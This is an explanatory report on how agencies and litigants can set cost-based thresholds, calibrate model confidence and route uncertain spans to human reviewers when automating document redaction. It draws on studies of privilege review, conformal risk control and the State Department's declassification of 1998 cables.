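The price of a review also varies. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) cites rates from about $40 an hour for contract attorneys to $1,000 for associates at large firms. Five dollars pays for seven and a half minutes of the contract attorney's time or 18 seconds of the associate's. The paper also cites earlier work in which reviewers took longer to decide on sensitive documents, so the average cost of a review probably understates the cost of reviewing hard cases.

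Some agencies will find it easier to say how many spans their staff can review than what a review is worth. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form in that case. The agency ranks spans by the expected harm of the less harmful automatic choice and escalates from the top until the reviewers run out of time. The same ranking works for an agency that wants to keep the average harm from automatic decisions below a limit. Both kinds of agency must still decide how much worse a miss is than an over-redaction, because the ranking depends on it.

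### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers make both kinds of error. Suppose a reviewer releases a share m of the spans that need withholding and withholds a share f of those that don't. The expected cost of escalating is then

r + p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_over

The system should escalate a span only if the cost of review, including the expected cost of the reviewer's errors, is lower than the expected cost of either withholding or releasing the span automatically. If the reviewer misses 10% of protected spans and wrongly withholds 5% of harmless ones, the range of probabilities that justifies review shrinks from 0.25%–90% to about 0.42%–17%.

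The upper edge falls so far because a reviewer can release something that the system would have withheld. For the recommendation in Maya's email, at 60%, withholding automatically costs $20 on average. Sending it to this reviewer costs about $126, of which $120 is the risk that the reviewer wrongly releases it. Even a reviewer who makes each kind of error only 1% of the time lowers the upper edge to 64%. When a miss is very expensive, a mediocre reviewer can make results worse on the spans that seem to need a second opinion most.

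This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on every span and makes the final decision. It also assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

### Pricing mistakes in a lawsuit

The $2,000 and $5 in the example above come from *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* (Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, 2017), which shows how lawyers might arrive at such figures. Lawyers might estimate a 2% chance that handing over one privileged document leads to a $100,000 settlement, so each miss would cost $2,000 on average.

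For the opposite error, withholding a document that isn't privileged, they might expect no penalty until the party has withheld 4% more documents than are privileged. Past that point, a judge might order the party to hand over everything it had claimed as privileged, and the party would rather settle for $100,000 than do that. If there are 500 privileged documents, the limit is 20 mistakes, so each one costs $5,000 when the settlement is spread evenly across them.

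In this lawsuit, wrongly withholding a document costs two and a half times as much as wrongly handing one over. Without a reviewer, the party should withhold a document only if the probability that it qualifies for withholding is above 5,000 / 7,000, or 71%. The threshold in the FOIA example was 2.4%, although wrongly releasing a document cost the same. The thresholds differ only because wrongly withholding costs more in a lawsuit, where an opponent with lawyers can take the matter to a judge. A journalist with a FOIA request can sue too, but seldom has $100,000 of leverage.

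Oard and colleagues sort documents by the expected cost of a mistake and have lawyers review down the list until that cost falls below $5. Under this rule, lawyers may have to review every document or none. In one illustration, the researchers assume that the system's probability of making each error is between 5% and 95%. With $125,000 at stake and 10,000 privileged documents, each error costs $62.50. Even at the lowest probabilities, the expected cost is $6.25 per document, so lawyers should review every document. With $3,000 at stake and 5,000 privileged documents, the expected cost never reaches $5, so they should review none.

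These boundaries are rough because the equation leaves out how likely a document is to be privileged in the first place. The researchers present their numbers only as illustrations and recommend rerunning the model with different assumptions. They also suggest reviewing a little further down the list than the model indicates, to allow for surprises. They cite the example of James Webb, the head of NASA, who told President Kennedy that the Apollo program would cost $20 billion when his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion.

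### MINECORE

A year later, the same three researchers published a fuller method, MINECORE, in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018). A party can hand a document over, enter it on a privilege log (the list of withheld documents that the opponent may contest), or leave it out as nonresponsive. Each action can be wrong in two ways, so lawyers supply six error costs. One classifier estimates the probability that the document is responsive and another the probability that it is privileged. MINECORE combines these probabilities with the error costs and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

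It then calculates how much a reviewer's answer would save. In one of the paper's examples, which uses small made-up costs, a document is 90% likely to be responsive and 70% likely to be privileged. Without a review, the cheapest action is to hand it over, at an expected cost of 3.45, because logging a nonresponsive document would be very expensive. If a junior lawyer finds the document responsive, that risk disappears and logging becomes cheapest, at 2.40. If the lawyer finds it nonresponsive, the party leaves it out at no cost. The expected cost after the lawyer's answer is therefore 0.9 × 2.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.16, a saving of 1.29. The lawyer's time costs 1, so the review is worthwhile.

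MINECORE ranks every document by this expected saving. Junior lawyers work down the list, checking for responsiveness, and stop when the saving no longer exceeds the cost of a review. The system then updates its estimates and ranks the documents again for senior lawyers, who check for privilege. If time runs out, the lawyers have already done the reviews with the highest expected savings.

Oard and colleagues asked two lawyers and a technical expert to supply costs, each with a real case in mind. All three priced a responsiveness check at $1 and a privilege check at $5. No public collection had suitable labels for both decisions, so the researchers simulated the reviews with Reuters news stories, using one topic for responsiveness and another for privilege, and assumed that reviewers made no mistakes. They trained the classifiers on 23,149 stories and tested them on 199,328, using 120 pairs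 of topics.

The table shows the main costs each expert gave and the median results. If nobody reviews a document that the party knows to be responsive, the party should log it when its probability of privilege is above the threshold.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Logging a document that the party should hand over | $150 | $10 | $1 |
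| Threshold for logging | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Total cost, no human review | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost, full human review | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |
| Total cost, MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |

With the first expert's costs, MINECORE was 22% cheaper than automation alone and 71% cheaper than full review. Lawyers checked fewer than 10% of documents for responsiveness and fewer than 4% for privilege. With the second expert's costs, MINECORE saved only about 2% compared with automation alone.

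The third expert assigned the highest cost to a leak, yet with these costs MINECORE sent no documents to a reviewer. Wrongly logging a document cost only $1, so paying $5 to check whether it was privileged was never worthwhile. The last row of the earlier table shows the same effect. A high cost for misses does not by itself lead to careful review, because the system can withhold documents instead.

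The researchers also tried a more obvious method. Lawyers review the same number of documents but choose those with probabilities closest to 50%, and the system decides the rest at a 50% threshold. With the first expert's costs, this came to $106,000, more than setting thresholds by cost with no review. The spans a system is least sure about are often not the ones where a mistake would be most expensive.

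News topics are a rough substitute for legal privilege, so the exact savings may not carry over to real lawsuits. The simulation also favored automation by ignoring the cost of building the classifiers, and favored manual review by assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023), in *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review*, repeated the simulation on 100,000 of the stories to see whether better training would help. When they picked training documents at random, as in 2018, the average total cost was $38,589 with the first expert's figures. When the system instead chose the training documents, half because it was unsure about them and half because they looked relevant, the cost fell to $19,890. With the other two experts' figures, it fell by 56% and 60%. These totals leave out the cost of labeling the training documents, which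 was the same for each method, so the percentage saving would be smaller if it were included.

The researchers also tried a standard correction for cases where a class is more common in the training documents than in the rest. After the better training, it raised the cost back up from $19,890 to $33,504. The correction had worked well on similarly imbalanced training sets when the documents within each class were chosen at random, but it failed when the system had chosen the documents itself. The cost matrix and the decision rule were the same in all of these runs, so changes in the probabilities alone changed the total cost by tens of percent or more.

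### The cost ratio inside an F2 score

Developers who never mention costs still choose a ratio when they choose how to score a system. The F2 score, by which Larooij and Graus ranked their models, can be written in terms of the errors:

F2 = 5 × correct redactions / (5 × correct redactions + 4 × misses + over-redactions)

The cost ratio isn't exactly four to one, even though a miss adds four times as much to the bottom of the fraction as an over-redaction. The bottom equals four times the number of spans that need protection, plus the number of spans the system withholds. Withholding one more span therefore adds 1 to the bottom and, on average, 5 × p to the top, which raises the score if p is greater than F2 / 5.

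Larooij and Graus's best local model had an F2 of 0.73. Its score would improve if it withheld any further sentence with more than about a 15% chance of needing redaction. Under the two-way rule, that threshold treats a miss as nearly six times as bad as an over-redaction. For a worse model with an F2 of 0.5, the threshold would be 10% and the ratio nine to one, yet the harm from releasing a particular sentence is the same whichever model reads it. Oard and colleagues observe that F1, which weights recall and precision equally, also determines a cost matrix that nobody has chosen directly.

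The ratio between the two costs can change which policy looks best. If a miss costs $2,000 and an over-redaction costs $50, the local model's 258 misses and roughly 870 over-redactions cost about $560,000, while withholding all 4,502 sentences would cost about $161,000. Withholding everything is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than about nine times as much as an over-redaction. The $2,000 figure is the price of a leaked identity, and few suggestions in old White House memos could do that much harm, which is a good reason not to apply it to official advice. A flawless reviewer could read every sentence for about $23,000, far less than either automatic policy would cost at these prices.

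### Who sets the costs

MINECORE counts only the costs to the party withholding documents. In a lawsuit, the opponent can seek sanctions for over-withholding, so the withholding party bears some of the harm it causes. An agency answering a FOIA request faces less risk of being penalized for over-withholding. It might count lawsuits and bad publicity as costs of a miss but leave the public's loss out of the cost of an over-redaction. The calculation would look rigorous, but the threshold would fall toward zero.

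This is a reason for someone other than the withholding body to set the costs, or at least to approve them. Oard and colleagues expect that opposing lawyers would have to agree on both the costs and the way of estimating errors. A FOIA requester takes part in no such negotiation, so a court or an information commissioner might have to approve them instead. Publishing the figures would also help, because a requester can argue that $50 is too low for a blacked-out paragraph but can't challenge an official's unstated habit of withholding when in doubt.

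Even people with no interest in secrecy will struggle to put a dollar figure on each error. The experts' prices for wrongly logging a document ranged from $1 to $150, although they had different cases in mind. Oard and colleagues also note that people find it hard to compare uncertain losses with definite expenses. But exact figures are often unnecessary. If a miss costs anywhere between $500 and $20,000, and the other costs in the FOIA example stay the same, the system should still send every span between 1% and 90% to a flawless reviewer. Only the decision for spans below 1% depends on the exact cost of a miss.

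### Harms that do not add up

The rules above count the cost of each span separately, which is often wrong for names. Suppose Maya's name appears 100 times in a file and the system has a separate 1% chance of missing each mention. It then has a 63% chance of leaking at least one. If readers can tell that the other boxes cover the same person, one leak reveals the name under all of them. A second leak does little further harm, but the total cost still rises by another $2,000. An agency can avoid much of this problem by grouping the mentions of a name and making one decision, with one cost, for the whole group.

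The costs of over-withholding can't simply be added up either. In the 2017 lawsuit example, the average of $5,000 represents a series of mistakes that cost nothing, followed by one that costs $100,000. Molinari and colleagues likewise say that treating costs as a simple sum is probably a limitation, since a few errors may have no consequences while many have serious ones. In a FOIA release, an average of $50 could describe 9,999 boxes that hide nothing of interest and one that hides $500,000 worth of wrongdoing. Even if the average is correct, a system relying on it has no reason to treat that one box differently.

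### Where the law leaves no room for balancing

The law gives agencies and filers no discretion over some redactions. Civil Rule 5.2, for example, requires a filer to shorten a Social Security number in a court filing, however useful the full number might be to readers. The harm from each kind of error matters only when the system is unsure whether nine digits are a Social Security number.

The law also limits how cautiously an agency can redact. With a threshold of 2.4%, an agency could black out a sentence that its own system rates 97% likely to be public. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify the redaction, and the severity of a miss is not one of FOIA's nine exemptions. Exemption 6 does involve weighing privacy against the public interest, but the agency must weigh them for the information in question rather than rely on an average harm per error.

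An agency can still use costs to decide which spans to release automatically and which to send to a reviewer, while setting a separate legal minimum for automatic withholding. With a minimum of 90%, the recommendation in Maya's email would go to a reviewer even if that reviewer sometimes made mistakes. Under the cost rule alone, the system would withhold it because the reviewer who misses 10% of protected spans is too risky. The agency may not withhold text merely because its reviewers are unreliable, so it would have to pay for better review.

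## Whether the system's confidence can be trusted

A cost rule works only if the probabilities are right. When a miss costs $2,000 and a review costs $5, a system should release a span that it gives a 0.2% chance of needing to be withheld, because the expected cost is $4. But if 2% of spans with that score actually need to be withheld, each release costs $40 on average, and the system should have asked a reviewer. A system is calibrated when its scores match the actual rates, so that about 5% of the spans it scores at 5% need to be withheld.

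### Where the scores come from

A token classifier gives every possible label a raw number and converts these into probabilities that add up to 100%. They reflect the classifier's training data, so they may not match the rates in an agency's own files. The decoding step in OpenAI's Privacy Filter returns spans without probabilities, so Hsu and Berlin set thresholds for it using the highest probability that any token in a text received for each category. Several detectors in their comparison gave the maximum score to more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so no threshold could reduce the share flagged to 0.1%.

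A language model assigns a probability to each word it generates. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, point out that this probability describes the model's choice of words, not the chance that its answer is true. Many providers also don't disclose it. None of the 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* returned usable word probabilities. Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, but that number is also generated text.

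The system can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question several times. If the model withholds a sentence in seven runs out of ten, the confidence score for withholding it is 70%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six kinds of score on eight datasets, and agreement across ten answers was the best at separating good answers from bad ones on seven of them. On three datasets about finding names in text, agreement scored good answers higher than bad ones 65% to 72% of the time. Scores based on word probabilities did so only 51% to 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But ten runs take more computation than one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high score.

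Decision models have also existed since September 2026. The user supplies a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer instead of generating text. The first commercial one was Jev, from the company TypeSafe.

### How well models are calibrated

There appears to be no published test of calibration on redaction decisions. The nearest evidence comes from legal questions, medical text and other labeling tasks.

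Most of these studies report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that this measure can mislead. If 1% of spans need withholding, a program that scores every span 1% has no calibration error, even though it gives Maya Ortega's name the same score as a page number.

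Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with the 19 language models on social-science tasks such as recognizing hate speech and politeness. Across the 15 main tasks, the median calibration error of the language models' stated confidence ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Jev's was 0.157, and only three Claude models did better. But Jev's calibration varied so much by task that good calibration on one was little evidence of good calibration on another. When it rated empathy in peer-support conversations, it was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items, and only 38% of those answers were right.

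The source of the confidence score also matters, but no source is always best. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model's stated probability had a calibration error of 0.31 on one medical dataset, against 0.15 for its word probabilities. On another dataset, the stated probability did better, with an error of 0.09 against 0.23. More context does not always help either. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) tested how well models classify companies' activities under EU rules, and Gemini Flash 2.5 had its worst calibration error, 0.684, when given the full annual report.

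The evidence from law is more limited. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that three chatbots' average stated confidence was between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10, even on recent changes in the law, where they were less accurate. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. The paper does not treat these rates as a formal measure of calibration.

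*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) is closer to the hard cases in redaction. It tested models on identifying implicit citations of law in French court decisions, and every model was worse calibrated on passages where the expert annotators disagreed. One of them, LawMA-8B, raised false alarms on 6.0% of passages where the experts agreed and 15.6% where they disagreed. A redaction system's scores may likewise be least reliable on disputed material such as talking points. The right score for such material is itself unclear, since a system calibrated to one of Baron and colleagues' two lawyers would be wrong by the other's standard.

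### Recalibrating with labeled samples

An agency can correct the scores without retraining the model. Oard and colleagues describe a simple version for privilege review, which works for redaction as follows:

1. Run the system on a batch of the agency's own documents and sort the spans by score.
2. Divide the spans into score ranges and draw a random sample from each.
3. Have people label the sampled spans, preferably without seeing the scores.
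4. Calculate the share in each range that needed withholding, and use it in place of the original score.

Suppose an agency does this with 100,000 spans and labels 200 from each range. The numbers are invented.

| Score range | Average score | Spans in range | Labeled | Needed withholding | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.2% | 92,000 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% to 10% | 4% | 4,000 | 200 | 18 | 9% |
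| 10% to 50% | 30% | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 50% to 90% | 75% | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Above 90% | 97% | 1,000 | 200 | 176 | 88% |

The agency can interpolate for scores between two averages. The date "3/14/11" in Maya's email scored 5%, slightly above the second row's average, so its corrected probability is about 10%. It still goes to a reviewer, but the expected harm from releasing it has doubled. The system would have automatically withheld the spans in the last row, which had an average score of 97%. Their observed rate of 88% puts them just inside the review band, which ends at 90%, so they now go to a reviewer too.

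Rafe and Das used this kind of sampling on Jev's readings of Texas police crash reports. Jev had estimated how likely each report was to mention, for example, a medical emergency or a wrong-way driver. For every question, fewer than 3% of the reports scored between 30% and 70%, so a purely random sample would have contained very few uncertain cases. The researchers instead drew from five score ranges and obtained 2,416 usable human judgments. To recalibrate the scores, they fitted a correction on half of the reports and measured it on the other half, because a correction always looks better on the labels that produced it. The correction cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. They also tested two general-purpose language models, and only one was already well calibrated, so an agency has to check whichever model it uses.

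A correction that works overall can fail for one kind of text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a decision model with a calibration error of 0.045 on all its Portuguese questions but 0.312 on those in the "datetime" category. A redaction system could have reliable confidence scores for names and unreliable ones for dates. The agency should recalibrate each kind of span separately if it has enough labels. Rafe and Das did so for any question with at least 20 positive labels and pooled the rest.

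### Why the lowest scores need the most checking

The reviewers found nothing to withhold in 200 spans from the lowest score range in the table, but that sample is too small to justify letting the system release all 92,000 spans in the range without anyone reading them. If 1.5% of those spans were protected, the range would hold 1,380 protected spans, more than any other row, and a sample of 200 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

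If a share q of the spans in a range needs withholding, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Under the resulting "rule of three", n checks without an error give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that fewer than 0.25% of released spans are misses, the agency needs to check 1,200 of them (3 / 0.0025) and find no misses. The stricter two-sided interval that Rafe and Das use would require about 1,475.

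Checking 1,200 spans at $5 each costs $6,000. Even if the sample contains no misses, there could be up to 230 among the 92,000. If it contains one miss, the agency needs about 1,900 checks to support the same claim. If a miss costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, the release cutoff falls to 0.025% and the required sample grows to 12,000.

The rule also requires each check to be independent evidence, and spans from the same document are not independent. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes software for removing identities from clinical notes, gives the example of a hospital acronym that a model can't read. If the acronym appears several times in one note, the same error is repeated each time. The agency should therefore spread its 1,200 spans over as many documents as possible. It should also allow for mistakes by the people checking. If they overlook 10% of protected spans, the sample has to grow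 to about 1,330. The sample must also include text the system didn't mark as a candidate, because a span the detector never found has no score.

Some models can't report a probability low enough to allow automatic release. Jev reports its scores in steps of 1%, and in 2.4 million answers Rafe and Das never saw it return zero. With a release cutoff of 0.25%, a system using those raw scores would never release anything automatically. Recalibration can show that only 0.1% of the spans scored 1% need withholding, but it can't separate the safest of those spans from the riskier ones, because they all have the same score.

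### Error and coverage

A system is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. It should also give its lowest scores to the decisions most likely to be wrong, so that a reviewer who checks the least confident decisions finds most of the mistakes. An error-versus-coverage curve measures this second property. The researcher sorts decisions from most to least confident, accepts a growing share of them without review (the coverage), and calculates the error rate among the accepted decisions at each point.

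*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. It reads an article about a medical trial and answers whether a treatment significantly increased or decreased an outcome, or made no significant difference.

| Coverage | Answers accepted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
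| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

A reviewer who checked the least confident fifth of the answers would see 64 of the 89 errors. Although the last row shows zero, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7% by the rule of three.

Kotte gives a formula for the minimum share of decisions that a system must hand over for review. If a model's error rate is μ and the target is α, that share is (μ − α) / (1 − α). To cut its error rate from 7.3% to 2.6%, Li's model would have to hand over about 5% of its decisions if it were less confident in every error than in any correct decision. It actually had to hand over 20%. Better confidence scores could lower that to about 5%, but no further.

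A single curve like this has the same weakness as accuracy, because when only 1% of spans need withholding, a program that releases everything already meets a 1% error target. Rafe and Das saw the same problem with rare events in crash reports, and measured errors only among the reports that Jev had flagged. They calculated that people would have to check 0.8% of the flagged reports for at least 90% of the rest to be correct. An agency needs one curve for errors among the spans its system withholds and another for misses among the spans it releases.

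### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The agency collects n labeled documents and picks a limit, α. For each possible threshold, it calculates the share of protected spans the system would miss in each document. It then uses the highest threshold for which

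(sum of the n miss rates + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible result on the next document, in which the system misses everything. With 199 documents and a limit of 5%, the miss rates can add up to at most 9, so their average can be at most about 4.5%. With 19 documents, a threshold qualifies only if the system misses nothing, and with fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies.

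*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025), which sets out the formula for marking regions in images, states that the expected miss rate on a new case is guaranteed to be at most α. The miss rate here is the share of spans needing protection that the system misses, or one minus recall. A 5% limit on this rate is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.25% above, which was a share of released spans. In the earlier example of 10,000 spans, the system's ten misses were 10% of the protected spans but only 0.1% of the released ones.

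The guarantee does not limit over-redaction, so a system that withholds everything satisfies it. The standard proof requires that a more cautious threshold never makes the result worse. This holds for misses but not for precision, which can rise or fall as the system withholds more. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that approximate control is possible in such cases if the calibration sample is large enough.

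The guarantee also holds only on average. *ReCIRC* (2026) notes that the method can overprotect easy cases while leaving hard ones above the limit. If a system misses nothing in 90 typed letters and half of the protected spans in 10 scanned forms, its average miss rate is 5%, but the people named on the forms get little benefit. A single threshold can also work unevenly across languages. With the same settings for every language, Hsu and Berlin's detector found all the card, Social Security and tax numbers in the English examples that both sets of labels marked as positive, but only about 65% of those in the Hindi and Telugu examples.

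A related method, conformal prediction, can identify which cases should go to a person. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) have a system list every answer that is plausible at a chosen error rate and decide alone if there is only one. A redaction system would send a span to a person when both "withhold" and "release" were on the list. The researchers have so far tested the method only on images.

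### When the documents change

All of these methods assume that new documents resemble the ones people labeled. The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new document could just as well have been one of the calibration documents. A random sample from a single batch meets this condition. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that recalibrated confidence from a small Llama model remained reliable on new questions from the same benchmark.

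A threshold calibrated on past requests may not work for next month's. Suppose an agency calibrates on typed letters in which birth dates follow the words "date of birth", and then receives phone screenshots that say "turning 15 on the 14th!" The detector may score those dates so low that the system releases them under the old threshold. The same can happen when a new author refers to clients by nickname or when a document uses another agency's case-number format.

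Kotte tested such a move using a variant of conformal risk control that limits the error rate with 90% confidence instead of on average. On new data from the same source, the version that approved the most thresholds exceeded its limit in only 1 of 409 cases. When he set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, such as from news articles to informal online posts, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 trials. The new data was hard for the models, which were wrong 40% to 84% of the time and could have stayed within the limit only by declining many of the questions. A move between two offices' emails would probably raise the error rate less, but the agency can't know how much until it labels some of the new emails.

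Adjusting the threshold during those trials did not keep the error rate within the limit. A stricter monitor did, by declining to answer whenever it couldn't show that the rate was within the limit, but it needed the correct answer to every question, including those it had declined. In redaction, reviewers supply answers only for the spans the system escalates, and the misses are among the spans it releases by itself. When a new kind of document arrives, it is safer to suspend automatic release for it, label a fresh sample and recalibrate.

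### Confident errors

A well-calibrated system can still make confident errors. If 92,000 spans are correctly scored as having a 0.1% chance of needing to be withheld, about 92 of them do need it, and the scores don't show which. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Jev was wrong on 6 of the 819 Portuguese answers in which it had at least 97% confidence. That error rate, about 0.7%, is below the 3% its confidence allowed, but it would be about three times the 0.25% limit if the answers were released spans.

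A blind spot is worse because it makes the confidence score wrong too. In one case in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, Meta AI relied on a settled reading of a 2018 amendment, overlooked that the court had recalled an earlier ruling on it, and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. A redaction system could make the same kind of error about a privilege that a recent judgment had changed. It could also read "Rose" in "Rose by the window, no visitors" as a flower rather than a patient. If it gives "Rose" a 0.01% chance of being a name, a threshold low enough to catch it would also send nearly every harmless word to a reviewer.

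A second detector can catch some of these errors if it works differently from the first. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's more confident answers and sent the rest to Gemma 4 31B, a language model. The median accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 62.6% for Gemma alone, because the two models made different mistakes. But Gemma did not check Jev's more confident answers, so it could not correct errors among them. To catch those errors, both detectors have to check everything, and a disagreement has to count as a reason for review.

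Even then, different models share many of their errors. Gemma and Li's model answered the same 1,218 medical questions. Li's model got 89 wrong, and Gemma got 52 of those wrong too. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 11. A second language model may therefore remove less than half of the first one's errors, and an agency that multiplies two 10% miss rates to get 1% will badly overestimate its safety.

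A detector that works differently from a language model has a better chance of finding what the model overlooks. A pattern search can catch every nine-digit number regardless of context, and a check against the client names in the case database would find Rose. Such tools raise many false alarms, so a reviewer should decide whether to withhold what they find. The second detector should not be able to release what the first one withheld, because it can undo correct redactions, as the later models did in Larooij and Graus's voting test.

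## When and how to pass a decision to a person

Every span in a released file is either visible or hidden, including those the system declined to decide on. Abstention means only that the system declines to decide, whereas escalation means that it sends the span to a person who will. Suppose a system abstains on "3/14/11" in the email about Maya Ortega's grant, and nobody follows up. If the software hides only the spans that someone has marked, the released email will show the date. If it holds back any document with an undecided span, the agency will release none of the email. An agency should find out which its software does before allowing the system to abstain.

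A system can also escalate without abstaining. It may be confident that a span needs withholding, but the agency may still want a person to confirm the decision.

### What an escalated case should contain

A reviewer who receives a highlighted date and a score of 5% has to work out what the problem is before solving it. The system can save that time by sending the span in its context, the rule in question, the reason for doubt and the action it will take if nobody answers. For two spans in Maya's file, the cases might look like this:

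| | The date | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The full email and the attached application form | The full email and the later replies |
| Rule | Exemption 6, personal privacy | Exemption 5, deliberative process |
| Reason for doubt | Could be a birth date or the date of a letter | The agency may have announced the new limit already |
| Question | Is this Maya's birth date? | Is the decision still open, and would release cause harm? |
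| Provisional action | Withhold | Withhold until the budget is out |

The reason for doubt determines who should get the case. Anyone with the application form can settle the date, but the recommendation has to go to someone who follows the budget. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical benchmark that makes a similar distinction. An AI agent auditing patient records can answer yes or no, or report that data is missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. More records may resolve a case with missing data, but an ambiguous one needs a clinician's judgment.

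The redaction tool that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing already gives its reasoning for every decision and refers to agency guidance, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's name for the AI.) Because a model can give a convincing reason for a wrong decision, a case passed to a reviewer should also include the passage that caused the doubt, so that the reviewer can check the reasoning against it.

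### The State Department's cables

The US State Department has used three outcomes, one of them "unsure", in large-scale reviews of its cables, the formal messages between Washington and its posts abroad. Under an executive order, classified records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a review finds grounds for an exemption. Jeffery Charlston, the head of the reviewing division, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that more than 100,000 cables a year need this review and that the number will exceed 650,000 by 2030.

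State Department reviewers used to open each cable and click "declassify" or "exempt". Eric Stein, a senior department official, told a federal advisory committee that they declassified 98% to 99% of the cables. He wondered why the department was putting so much labor into a decision that nearly always came out the same way. His remarks are in *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), a transcript published by the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman.

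In October 2022, five data scientists began training a model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then compared its output with the human decisions on about 78,000 cables from 1997. The two matched about 96% of the time, and the model could have cut the reviewers' work by up to 63%. Stein acknowledged that this method is risky because it treats the old human decisions as perfect.

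The model scores each cable from 0 to 1. Cables that score below 0.10 resemble those that people declassified, and cables that score above 0.90 resemble those they exempted. The rest go to a reviewer. The team chose these thresholds with a test error rate of 1%.

In 2023 the department ran the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. The first run took 20 minutes. Reviewers checked some of the results, the team retrained the model, and reviewers checked again. The figures come from a 2024 poster by Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*.

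| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model declassified | 60% | 91% |
| Model exempted | 1% | 1% |
| Model unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with "declassify" | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with "exempt" | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

The 8% understates how much work was left for people. By the end, reviewers had decided 20% of the cables, or about 24,000, because they reviewed every unsure cable and every proposed exemption. The poster credits retraining for the drop from 39%, but also notes that manual review had greatly reduced the number of unsure cables. An agency estimating its own staffing from this project should start from 20%.

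"Declassify" meant only that the State Department had no objection. Charlston wrote that cables containing another agency's secrets confused the model, and those cables have to go to that agency for a decision.

### Why the confident exemptions were less reliable

After retraining, reviewers disagreed with the model on about 10 of the 2,037 cables it had declassified and about 170 of the 405 it had exempted. Stehle and colleagues had expected 85% agreement on the exemptions but got 58.1%. They attribute the shortfall to reviewers misreading the declassification guidance, which they resolved by going over the policy with them. The 58.1% therefore partly reflects the reviewers' mistakes, and the poster gives no corrected figure.

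Even without that confusion, the model would have been less accurate on exemptions than on declassifications. In the first run, reviewers rejected 13% of its exemptions, and in the test on the 1997 cables it was right on 81.43% of exemptions and 99.29% of declassifications. Charlston describes it as overprotective by design. Its exemptions are less accurate mainly because so few cables need one. If only 58.1% of the roughly 1,200 exemptions made by the retrained model were correct, it would have wrongly withheld about 500 cables, which is 0.4% of the whole collection but two-fifths of everything withheld.

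A score above 0.90 evidently did not mean a 90% probability. If the department had let the model exempt cables on its own, historians would have lost access to records that nobody at the department wanted to keep secret, and they could not have known which ones. Checking every exemption also took little work, since the first run produced only 1,427. When a system withholds few records, an agency can have a person confirm every exemption, however confident the system is.

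The 99.5% agreement rate also needs care, because people declassify about 98% of cables, and a program that declassified everything would agree with them about 98% of the time. The department accepted the model's decision on 80% of the cables, or about 97,000. At the second check's rate of disagreement, reviewers would have objected to roughly 480 of those. Reviewers exempted about 2,400 cables in total, so the process may have caught only five in six of the cables that needed protection. Based on the first check's figures, the number missed would be nearer 100. Ten disagreements are too few to show which estimate is closer, and some of the ten may come from the same misreading of the guidance.

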